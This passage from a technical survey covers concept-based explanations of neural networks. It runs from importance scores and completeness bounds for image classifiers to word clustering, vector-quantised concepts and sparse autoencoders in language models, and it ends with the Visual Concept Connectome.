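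A less demanding check is to compare a ranking with a random one. *Beyond Heatmaps* does this for a new classifier that makes its predictions from NMF concepts. On the vehicle photographs, deleting concepts in order of importance gave an area of 0.706, against 0.855 for a random order. Insertion gave 0.941 against 0.863. The ranking beat the random order on both measures, so the scores clearly contain some information.

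### Earlier layers

The optimality proof does not hold at earlier layers because the rest of the network is no longer linear. The effect of removing a concept then depends on which other concepts are present, so the concept has no fixed contribution $c_j$.

Suppose $y = \max(u_1, u_2) + \tfrac12 u_3$, which a network with ReLUs can compute, and all three coefficients are 1, so the score is 1.5. If we remove one concept, removing the third lowers the score most, to 1. Removing only the first or only the second has no effect, because the maximum is still 1. But if we remove two concepts, removing the first and second lowers the score most, to 0.5. No single removal order is therefore best at both steps. Occlusion gives the first two concepts an importance of 0, although together they account for most of the score.

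Fel's group also ran the tests on four successive blocks of a ResNet50. All three measures, averaged over eight importance methods, improved towards the output. The extraction measures also tended to be best at the last block, and the group recommend the last layer for both extraction and importance. The importance results partly follow from the argument above, since scores are easier to get right where the remaining computation is simple. They don't show that the concepts themselves are better there, and the CRAFT study had warned that late layers merge concepts which earlier layers keep apart.

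### From single images to a whole class

ACE, ICE and CRAFT mostly report how important a concept is for a class. Attribution gives a score for each image, which Fel's group call local importance. The difference matters when the images in a class vary a lot. In the example, the concept (2, 1) has an average importance of 2, but its importance is 0 for the image with activation (1, 2). An average is especially misleading for misclassified images, which are often unusual examples of their class.

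Fel's group therefore split global importance into prevalence and reliability. A concept's prevalence is how often it is the most important concept in an image. Its reliability is the network's accuracy on the images where it is the most important. They extracted the concepts with NMF at the penultimate layer and scored them with integrated gradients.

For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In the others, the network relied mainly on the shape of a lemon wedge, on green objects hanging in a tree, or on a pile of round yellow objects. When it relied mainly on the pile, it classified only 40% of the images correctly. This figure comes from at most a tenth of the lemon images, and it doesn't show that the pile caused the errors, because photographs of piles may be difficult for other reasons.

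The concepts also helped explain some mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

For espresso, the most common concept was the coffee in the cup. In other images the network relied mainly on foam and bubbles, latte art, a transparent cup with foam and black liquid, or the cup's handle. The group showed these differences on a map that places images close together if their concepts have similar importance scores. Two espresso photographs that look different can be neighbours if the network relies mainly on the handle in both. The group published these maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

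Prevalence counts only the top concept in each image, so a concept that always comes a close second has a prevalence of 0, however much it contributes. The averages of the local scores are therefore still useful alongside prevalence.

### Bounds on completeness

The extraction formula minimises reconstruction error, but a user mainly wants to know how well the concepts account for the output. Kůr and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect the two. They treat extraction as an encoder $E$, which turns an activation into coefficients, followed by a decoder $D$, which rebuilds the activation. They then define three errors, each the square root of an average squared difference over a set of inputs:

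- The reconstruction error RE compares the activation $h(x)$ with its reconstruction $D(E(h(x)))$.
- The fidelity error FE compares the network's output $f(x)$ with $g(D(E(h(x))))$, the output after reconstruction.
- The model completeness error MCE compares $f(x)$ with the best prediction that any function could make from the coefficients $E(h(x))$.

Unlike the completeness score of 2020, MCE compares the outputs themselves rather than accuracies. The three errors satisfy

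$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L_g \cdot \mathrm{RE},$$

where $L_g$, the Lipschitz constant of $g$, is the largest factor by which the upper layers can magnify a difference between two activations.

The first inequality holds because decoding the coefficients and applying $g$ is one way to predict the output from them, so the best way cannot be worse. The second holds because the outputs for an activation and its reconstruction differ by at most $L_g$ times the distance between the two. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root preserves the inequality.

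In the example, k-means moved two of the three activations by a squared distance of 0.5, so RE is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58. The class scores changed from 3, 0 and 3 to 1.5, 1.5 and 3, so FE is $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22. For a linear score, $L_g$ is the length of the weight vector (2, −1), which is 2.24, and the bound is 1.29. MCE is also 1.22, because the first two images have the same coefficients and any function of the coefficients must give them the same score. Their original scores were 3 and 0, so a shared score of 1.5 minimizes the squared error.

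The bound guarantees that a small reconstruction error means a small loss of completeness, but a large error can occur with little or no loss. In the St Bernard example, leaving out the grass gave the larger reconstruction error but didn't change the logit.

Kůr and colleagues measured how tight the bound is for a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs. They tried PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, each with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound at the penultimate layer and about a tenth one stage earlier, almost regardless of the method or number of concepts. The example comes much closer to its bound because its k-means errors lie nearly in the direction that matters most for the class. In the real network, most of the error lay in directions that hardly affect the logits. At the earlier stage, errors at different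 positions in the image also partly cancelled. The first inequality was much tighter, as other functions of the coefficients reduced the fidelity error by at most 9%.

The bound was valid, but the errors were large. The logit of the predicted class was typically off by about 6, and a change that size multiplies the odds of the class by roughly 400. Such errors are not surprising when 1,000 classes share at most 50 concepts, but they show that the guarantee is useful in practice only when the reconstruction is very good.

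*FACE* (2025) targets the output directly by adding a second term to the NMF problem, the KL divergence between the network's predictions for the original and the rebuilt activations. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The added term penalises errors that change the prediction, so it reduces the fidelity error without having to remove every harmless error first. On three image collections, FACE reported better faithfulness and sparser explanations than earlier methods.

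### Whether the importance scores add up

Ideally, the importance scores of an image plus a baseline, the output when all coefficients are 0, add up to the output. Kůr and colleagues call the typical difference between this sum and the output after reconstruction the additivity error. The total error of an explanation is at most the fidelity error plus the additivity error. The fidelity error comes from what the concepts fail to capture, and the additivity error from how the method divides the rest among them.

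If the decoder and the upper layers are both linear, apart from a constant, the additivity error is 0. Occlusion and gradient-input then both give the contributions $c_j$, which sum to the output by definition. Insertion, a third rule that adds a single concept to the baseline and records the change, gives the same contributions.

With $y = \max(u_1, u_2) + \tfrac12 u_3$, the rules no longer give the same scores. The output is 1.5, but insertion gives importance scores of 1, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 2.5 because the first two concepts each get full credit for the same effect. Occlusion gives 0, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 0.5.

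For smooth functions, the group prove that the additivity error is at most

$$M \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|E(h(x))\|^4},$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the slope can change. A function with little curvature is almost linear, so the scores almost add up. In practice this bound is too loose to be useful. For the autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the total error was hundreds of times larger than the error itself. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't even seem to cover this decoder. It contains a ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite $M$ exists, and the group estimated $M$ from sampled points. The same problem affects the earlier layers of most image classifiers, which is where a guarantee would be most useful.

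With 50 concepts, the measured additivity error reached 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion, but it stayed below 0.25 throughout for gradient-input. Going from 5 to 50 concepts reduced the fidelity error, but insertion's total error hardly changed because its additivity error grew.

None of these errors depends on what the concepts mean. For example, if each unit of a layer is treated as a concept, the units rebuild every activation perfectly, so their reconstruction, fidelity and completeness errors are all 0. At the last layer, their contributions also add up exactly. Kůr and colleagues write that their guarantees concern how well the output can be recovered, and that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation.

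## Concepts in language models, from clusters to sparse autoencoders (2022 to 2026)

Most of the methods described so far start from photographs of one class. A language model trained only to predict words has no such classes, so researchers have to find its concepts in the activations that ordinary text produces. One early approach clustered words, much as ACE clusters image segments.

### Clustering words in context

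A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at every layer. The activation depends on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" has different activations in sentences about rivers and loans. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered these activations from BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They sampled 250,000 news sentences and dropped function words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens.

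Hierarchical clustering starts with every activation in its own cluster and keeps merging two clusters at a time. Dalvi's group used Ward's criterion, which picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between activations and their cluster's centre. If two clusters have $m$ and $n$ members and their centres lie a distance $d$ apart, merging them adds

$$\frac{mn}{m+n}\,d^2.$$

With the four activations 1, 2, 8 and 9, merging 1 with 2 adds 0.5, as does merging 8 with 9. Merging the two pairs would add 49, so that happens last. The merges form a tree, which also shows which clusters are closely related. The group cut each layer's tree at 1,000 clusters. Two standard methods for choosing this number gave unreliable results, so the group looked for a value that avoided both very large clusters and many tiny ones.

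Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful. Their agreement was reasonable but far from complete (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also found that 142 of 187 clusters formed a broader meaningful group when merged with the most closely related cluster, as clusters of American and British rock bands would.

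Some clusters follow distinctions that standard lists of labels lack. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the cluster closest to it contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. A grammatical tagger labels both as "cardinal numbers". Other clusters separated land animals, sea animals and flying animals. To see how much a fixed list would have missed, Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as matching a label if the label applied to at least 90% of its tokens. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. The part-of-speech figure rose to 50% when they used nine broad categories instead of the detailed ones. Not all the unmatched clusters are new concepts, since the threshold is strict and the annotators could not interpret about one cluster in eight.

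Other clusters suggested biases. One grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeping", the last from a headline about welfare staff whose sex was not stated. Dalvi's group warn that a program that decides on loans should not rely on such associations. But the procedure only extracts clusters, so it can't show whether any of BERT's predictions depend on this one. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) partly addresses this with a method called LACOAT, which keeps the same clustering but, for text classifiers, also clusters the special token from which the classifier makes its prediction.

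The main obstacle is memory. Ward's method needs the distances between all pairs of activations, and 200,000 activations have about 20 billion pairs. Dalvi's group put the memory needed at about 400 gigabytes. Ten times as much text would need a hundred times as much memory, or about 40 terabytes.

### Vector-quantised concepts

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, avoid comparing pairs by training a small network on the activations while the language model stays frozen. The network has three parts:

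1. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a vector $z$ of the same size. It is mostly linear, with a small nonlinear correction.
2. The codebook is a list of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The method replaces $z$ with the nearest of them, $e_j$.
3. The decoder uses $e_j$ to compute $\hat a$, an approximation of the original activation.

Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + 0.25\,\|z - e_j\|^2.$$

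The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook. Choosing the nearest vector is a discrete step with no useful derivative, so the gradient skips it and passes straight from the decoder to the encoder. A separate rule updates the codebook by moving each $e_j$ slowly towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. If an entry goes unused for too long, the method restarts it at a vector that the codebook represents badly. After training, a concept is the average of the encoded activations assigned to one entry, together with their words.

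Apart from the encoder and decoder, this method is close to k-means run on small batches of data, which explains most of the results on time and memory. On film reviews, it processed 500,000 tokens in about 9 minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while k-means took about 7 minutes with 17.5 gigabytes. LACOAT's hierarchical clustering took 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, used 229 gigabytes for 200,000, and failed on anything larger. The method does use less time and memory than hierarchical clustering, but its memory advantage over k-means depends on how k-means is run, since k-means can also work in batches.

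Yu's group compared the methods by taking the activation used to produce the model's answer, removing the direction of its concept, and measuring how much the model's confidence changed. They count a larger change as better. The new method came first in six of the nine comparisons in their main results, mostly on newer models. For toxic comments and Llama 2, for example, it changed confidence by 0.123, compared with 0.080 for LACOAT and 0.050 for k-means. K-means was slightly ahead on two of the three datasets for RoBERTa. For the two clustering methods, the removed direction is an average of activations, which also includes whatever all activations share, so part of the change may be unrelated to the concept.

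The group also had three language models rank the explanations for 600 texts. The new method had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings, though one of these wins was narrow (2.00 against 2.05 and 2.07). Vector quantisation seems about as good as clustering, sometimes better, and far easier to scale than hierarchical clustering.

All three methods still assign each token to exactly one concept. Dalvi's group describe a cluster of first names of German footballers, all at the start of a sentence, which needs separate labels for nationality, sport, kind of name and position in the sentence. If a model distinguishes 50 nationalities, 50 professions and two positions, covering every combination takes 5,000 clusters, but 102 vectors are enough if each activation is the sum of a nationality vector, a profession vector and a position vector.

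### More concepts than dimensions

NMF already represents activations as sums of concepts, but it uses fewer concepts than the layer has units. Language models probably need more concepts than units. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

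Suppose a layer has only two units but stores three concepts, with the directions (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for computer code and (−0.5, −0.87) for sport. These point to the corners of a triangle. A French word has the activation (1, 0), whose dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving only French, so the network can read the concept without error.

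Concepts that occur together interfere with each other. French and code together give (0.5, 0.87), whose dot products with the three concept directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts appear at half strength. All three together give (0, 0), from which no concept can be read. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts sharing a space occur at once. This is less restrictive in large layers, because random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 2,048 units, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.02, compared with −0.5 in the triangle.

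If the hypothesis is right, examining single units is a poor way to find concepts. The first unit in the example responds to all three concepts, positively to French and negatively to the other two. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

The dictionary must also have more vectors than there are units. PCA can return at most two directions here. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, can rebuild every activation if subtraction is allowed, but neither stands for code or sport. A dictionary with three vectors can contain all the concepts, but then even non-negative coefficients are no longer unique. The activation (1, 0) equals the French vector, but it also equals twice the French vector plus the code vector plus the sport vector. To choose the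 first answer, a method must favor using few vectors at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) combines a large dictionary with a preference for few non-zero coefficients. For an activation $a$ and a dictionary of $M$ concept vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$, it computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_{j=1}^{M} u_j v_j.$$

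The first formula, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the typical form, is the encoder. It subtracts a baseline $b$, takes the dot product of the result with one row of weights per concept, adds a constant for each concept, and applies the ReLU. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the coefficients as in NMF, and adds the baseline back. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and vectors by gradient descent. In the original version, the loss for each activation is

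$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{M} u_j.$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of each coefficient, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The concept vectors must keep a length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller.

As an example, take the three vectors of the triangle as the dictionary and also as the encoder's weights, with $b = 0$, every entry of $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ equal to −0.1, and $\lambda = 0.1$. A French word has the activation (2, 0.2):

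1. The dot products with French, code and sport are 2, −0.83 and −1.17.
2. Adding −0.1 gives 1.9, −0.93 and −1.27, and the ReLU leaves 1.9, 0 and 0.
3. The decoder returns 1.9 times (1, 0), which is (1.9, 0).
4. The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, and the loss is 0.24.

The L1 penalty also makes concepts look weaker than they are. A coefficient of 2 rebuilds this activation best, but the loss is lowest at 1.95, because reducing the coefficient slightly lowers the penalty more than it raises the error.

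Two later designs avoid this problem. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. In the example, with $k = 1$ and no constants, the coefficient is exactly 2. But $k$ is the same for every token, whether it is a comma or the surprising end of a legal argument. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of non-zero coefficients over a batch. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each concept and leaves coefficients above it unchanged, so the number of non-zero coefficients can vary from token to token. Its penalty counts these coefficients instead of adding up their sizes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer JumpReLU as a slight improvement over the alternatives, but they have to approximate the penalty's gradient during training because a count changes in jumps.

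Large dictionaries tend to contain unused entries. If an entry's coefficient is zero for every activation, changing the entry slightly has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a small extra loss, introduced in 2024, that trains unused entries to rebuild what the others missed. By the end of training, almost all its dictionaries had a negligible number of unused entries.

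The encoder is fast because it computes all coefficients in one step, while NMF has to solve a minimisation problem for every new activation. However, the encoder can get coefficients wrong when concepts interfere. In the example, twice French plus once code is (1.5, 0.87), and its dot product with the code direction is 0, so the encoder would miss the code. Different weights can correct this mixture, but no single set of weights gives the right coefficients for all mixtures of two concepts in the triangle.

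### From thousands of entries to millions

Two papers brought the method to language models in 2023, both using a ReLU with the L1 penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked with small public models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed the 512 units of a single-layer toy model with dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), the entries found in 2023 were highly interpretable, and each mostly stood for one thing.

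In 2024, two companies applied the method to their own commercial models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the TopK version and trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. These results showed that the method could be scaled up, but only the companies could apply the dictionaries, because doing so requires access to the model's activations.

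Open dictionaries cover models with public weights. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of hundreds of autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma 2, in July of that year. Its successor came out in December 2025 and covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The company believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

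| Release | Models | Entries per dictionary | Active entries per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | 16,000 and 256,000 at every layer, up to 1 million at four layers | about 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 instruction-tuned, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 16,000 and 65,000 (1.7 billion model) | about 80 or 160 (1.7 billion model) |

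These sets differ in what they cover. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries describe the residual stream, the running vector to which each attention and MLP block in a transformer adds its output. McDougall's group and He's group also trained separate dictionaries on the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. Gemma Scope 2 also has dictionaries for the chat models, made by training the ordinary ones further on conversations. He's group covered only the early layers of their largest model and promised to publish the weights later.

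Outside these sets, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offers dictionaries for a larger model than any in the table. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting dictionaries, hosts many of these releases and lets users search over 50 million vectors. An addition from May 2026 covers small versions of Gemma 4 with 65,000-entry dictionaries. However, the Gemma Scope team says in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

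### What a larger dictionary gains

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured the benefit of size on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation. Each autoencoder used an average of 32 entries per token and trained on 1.28 billion tokens, with repeats allowed. The last column gives a range for the number of different activations needed to come within 0.005 of the best result.

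| Entries | Best explained variance | Different activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 to 40 million |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 to 80 million |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 to 160 million |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 to 320 million |

Every doubling helps, but by less each time. The group fitted the results with the formula

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the number of entries and $N$ is the number of activations, with repeats counting for less than new ones. The two subtracted terms shrink towards zero as the dictionary and the data grow. The remaining ceiling, $E_\infty$, came out at 0.760, so on this estimate a dictionary of any size would leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained at this layer with 32 active entries.

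Allowing more active entries seems to help more than enlarging the dictionary. After 640 million tokens, a JumpReLU dictionary with 32,000 entries and about 100 active ones reached 0.763, compared with 0.680 for BatchTopK with 32 active entries. Quadrupling the BatchTopK dictionary to 128,000 entries gave only 0.711. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are also different types of autoencoder, but TopK and BatchTopK hardly differed at equal sparsity, so the type probably explains little of the gain.

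Larger dictionaries need more varied data because their additional entries can represent rarer concepts. If tokens were independent, a concept that occurs with probability $p$ would be missing from $U$ activations with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, this probability is about 14% with 20 million activations and practically zero with 160 million. Repeating the same data does not add missing concepts. Koriagin and colleagues caution that neighbouring tokens are not independent, so this calculation helps explain the pattern but does not guarantee it.

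Explained variance is an incomplete guide to quality, as reconstruction error was for images. He and colleagues also replaced a model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. Doubling the active entries from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but generally improved the predictions. The additional entries must have restored small parts of the activations that the rest of the model uses to predict text.

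### One dictionary instead of one per class

CRAFT finds 25 concepts in the images of one class. For a layer of the same size, 2,048 units, a Qwen-Scope dictionary has at least 32,000 entries and applies to any text given to the model. Using one dictionary for all inputs avoids the duplicates that can arise when each class gets its own concepts, and we can see directly which inputs use an entry.

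Every layer has its own dictionary, so the problem returns in a different form. The 27-billion-parameter model in Qwen-Scope has 64 layers of 5,120 units, and each layer's dictionary has about 82,000 entries. That makes over 5 million concept vectors at one sparsity setting, and nothing links an entry for French in layer 20 to one in layer 21. The encoders and decoders together contain about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself. Larger dictionaries may also split one concept into several narrower ones.

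A shared dictionary also depends on its training text. Koriagin's group trained separate dictionaries on general web text, mathematics and Python code, each with 32,000 entries. The best explained variance ranged from 0.667 for mathematics to 0.716 for Python. The choice of text determines which concepts occur often enough to get an entry, although it is a less obvious decision than choosing photographs of a zebra.

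Concept discovery in language models also lacks a class label to narrow the search. The concepts that ACE returns for "police van" all come from photographs of police vans, so a person can look through the list and ask which ones matter. A list of 5 million entries is too long for anyone to look through. Language models can write descriptions of the entries, but someone who wants to explain a particular behaviour still has to find the relevant ones.

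A common solution is to compare two sets of texts. To find entries for a language or a style, Qwen-Scope's procedure collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, averages each coefficient within each set, and picks the entries with the largest difference. He's group looked for refusal entries by checking which ones were active, and how strongly, while a model refused a harmful request. As in TCAV, a person has to supply examples, but only to select from concepts that the autoencoder found without them. An analyst who compares refusals with ordinary answers can still discover an unexpected entry among the top results, but will miss behaviours that nobody thought to compare.

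### Importance without a class score

The importance scores for images measure the effect of a concept on the logit of one class. A language model returns a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. Before computing an importance score, researchers have to choose a single number to explain, such as the logit of one token at one position, the difference between two logits, or the average prediction error. An entry may matter for one of these and not for another, so it has no single importance score.

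Averaging importance over many inputs, as ICE does for a class, works badly here because most entries are almost always inactive. An entry that is active on one token in 100,000, and raises a logit by 5 on those tokens, has an average effect of 0.00005. An entry that is always active and raises the logit by 0.001 ranks 20 times higher, even though it never noticeably changes an answer. Importance is therefore more informative when measured on a single text, or on a narrow set of texts that share a behaviour.

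Sparsity makes the calculation easier on a single text because removing an inactive entry changes nothing. With 50 active entries per token, a 200-token text has 10,000 non-zero coefficients in one layer, compared with 6.5 million if all of the dictionary's roughly 32,800 entries were active. Testing 10,000 removals one by one is still slow, and there are dozens of layers. Sobol indices also require many random combinations. The optimality proof for the simpler scores doesn't apply to most of these dictionaries, because they describe earlier layers.

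A coefficient's strength measures how strongly a concept is present, not whether it affects the model's output. In one case from Qwen-Scope, a model answering an English prompt unexpectedly switched to Chinese. The Qwen team ranked the entries by strength, found a highly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English, which showed that the entry had affected the output.

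Yu and colleagues compared concepts from a Qwen-Scope sparse autoencoder with their own vector-quantised concepts. For the autoencoder, they assigned each token to its strongest dictionary entry, averaged the activations assigned to the same entry, and removed that average direction from the activation behind the model's answer. On film reviews, this changed the model's confidence by 0.058, against 0.296 for their own concepts. The gap was smaller on news topics, at 0.338 against 0.444. This is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders, because the test ignores every active entry except the strongest, and their own concepts were learned from texts for the same task. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the autoencoder as complementary to their method. The result does suggest that the strongest entry is often not the one that matters for the answer.

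The standard loss contributes to this problem, since it rewards reconstruction and ignores the model's output. McDougall's group therefore continued the training of a few Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with a loss that includes both:

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}.$$

MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence between the original and the new predictions, as in FACE. The factor $\alpha$ is approximately MSE divided by KL, which puts the two on the same scale, and training treats it as a constant. If MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, then $\alpha$ is 4, and with $\beta = 1$ both terms count equally. The KL term measures the effect of the whole reconstruction, so the importance of each entry has to be calculated separately.

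## Importance across layers and inside transformers (2024 to 2026)

At the last layer of an image classifier, several importance scores agree because the remaining step is linear. At earlier layers they can disagree, partly because they answer different questions. Suppose a network computes its dog score from the coefficients of three concepts, "ears", "muzzle" and "collar":

$$y = \min(1,\, u_1 + u_2) + 2u_3.$$

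Either ears or a muzzle is enough to give the first term its full value. If a photograph clearly shows ears and a muzzle but no collar, the coefficients are 1, 1 and 0, and the score is 1.

| Question | Ears | Muzzle | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: how fast does the score change as the coefficient rises slightly? | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removal: how far does the score fall if the coefficient becomes 0? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
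| Share of a total: how much of the score does the concept account for? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The shares come from integrated gradients. As ears and muzzle increase together from 0, the score rises until each reaches half strength, then stays at 1. Each therefore has an average slope of 0.5.

All three rows are correct. Adding a collar would raise the score most, although the photograph doesn't contain one. Removing any single concept doesn't lower the score, but ears and muzzle together account for all of it.

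### Connecting concepts from layer to layer

The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) from Kowal and colleagues scores the effect of a concept on concepts in later layers, as well as on the class. CRAFT also looks for sub-concepts in earlier layers, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributes. A VCC is a graph for one class, with concepts as its nodes and contributions as its connections. It takes three steps to build:

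1. **Segmentation.** The method takes 50 images of the class and starts at the last of the chosen layers, where it clusters the positions of each image's activation map into regions. It then enlarges each region to the finer grid of the layer before and clusters only the activations inside it. This continues down to the first chosen layer.
2. **Concepts.** The method blanks out everything outside a region, runs the result through the network, and averages the activation over positions. K-means then groups these averages at each layer into 25 clusters, and the method discards the small ones.
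3. **Connections.** A new score, ITCAV (interlayer testing with CAVs), measures how far each earlier concept pushes activations towards each later one.

Unlike ACE, VCC segments images by the activations of the layer it is studying. In a ResNet50, VCC's regions grew from 4.2% of the image at the first of four layers to 47.9% at the last, while ACE's stayed at around 2%. Some of this growth results from the method itself, because each region at an earlier layer lies inside a region from a later one.

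VCC blanks out the surroundings of a region because the region's activation could otherwise contain information from the rest of the image. But the resulting inputs are open to the same objection as ACE's padded segments, which is that they are unlike anything in the training data.

For ITCAV, let $a = h_j(x)$ be the activation of a region $x$ at the earlier layer $j$, and let $g_{j \to l}$ be the part of the network between that layer and the later layer $l$. The earlier concept has the CAV $v$, trained on its regions and on random images. The later concept has the cluster centre $q$. The sensitivity is

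$$S(x) = -\nabla_a \big\| g_{j \to l}(a) - q \big\|_2 \cdot v.$$

It is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activation closer to the centre. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but its text describes a positive value in this way.) The ITCAV score is the fraction of the later concept's regions $M_q$ with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{ITCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in M_q : S(x) > 0\}|}{|M_q|}.$$

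The method repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keeps only connections whose scores differ significantly from 0.5. It uses the ordinary TCAV score for connections from the last layer to the class.

When sensitivity is measured by distance to a concept's centre, its sign can depend on how strong the earlier concept is, even if that concept affects the later layer identically in each case. Suppose the network turns $(a_1, a_2)$ into $(a_1 + a_2, a_2)$, the later concept "wheel on the road" has its centre at (4, 1), and the CAV for "wheel" is (1, 0). A region with the activation (2, 1) gives (3, 1) at the later layer. A small step along the CAV moves this closer to the centre, so the sensitivity is 1. A region with a stronger wheel, (4, 1), gives (5, 1), which is already past the centre, so the same step moves it further away and the sensitivity is −1.

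A cluster's centre is the average of its members, so some members will usually lie beyond it. ITCAV can therefore be well below 1 even when the earlier concept strongly drives the later one. TCAV doesn't have this problem because a logit has no target value to overshoot.

One of the main findings Kowal's group reports is that connections are weaker in early layers and stronger near the output. In the ResNet50, the average connection score was 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48 for the first three layers and 0.92 for the last. But the last figure is a TCAV score and the others are ITCAV scores, so the change of formula may explain much of the jump. The step after the last layer is linear, so each TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1. The high average therefore means that nearly all the remaining concepts raise the logit, but it doesn't show by how much.

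### Suppressing concepts, and a tricycle taken for a rickshaw

To test whether the concepts matter to the network, Kowal's group suppressed them in 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. At each of four layers they picked one of the class's concepts at random and changed every activation $z$ to

$$z - \epsilon\, \frac{q}{\|q\|},$$

with larger and larger values of $\epsilon$. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, in all the networks they tested. For MobileNetv3, for example, Kowal and colleagues give an area under the accuracy curve of 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions.

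The difference is real, but a random direction is a weak control. A cluster centre contains whatever all activations have in common, so subtracting it weakens every activation along a direction in which they are all large, whereas a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most activations. Subtracting the average activation, or a concept from an unrelated class, would have been a stronger control.

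Kowal's group also checked the connections. For each concept, they averaged the scores along all paths to the class. They then showed the network each of the concept's regions alone and summed the resulting class logits. The average and the sum were positively correlated, but the correlation is harder to interpret because the sum also depends on how many regions a concept has.

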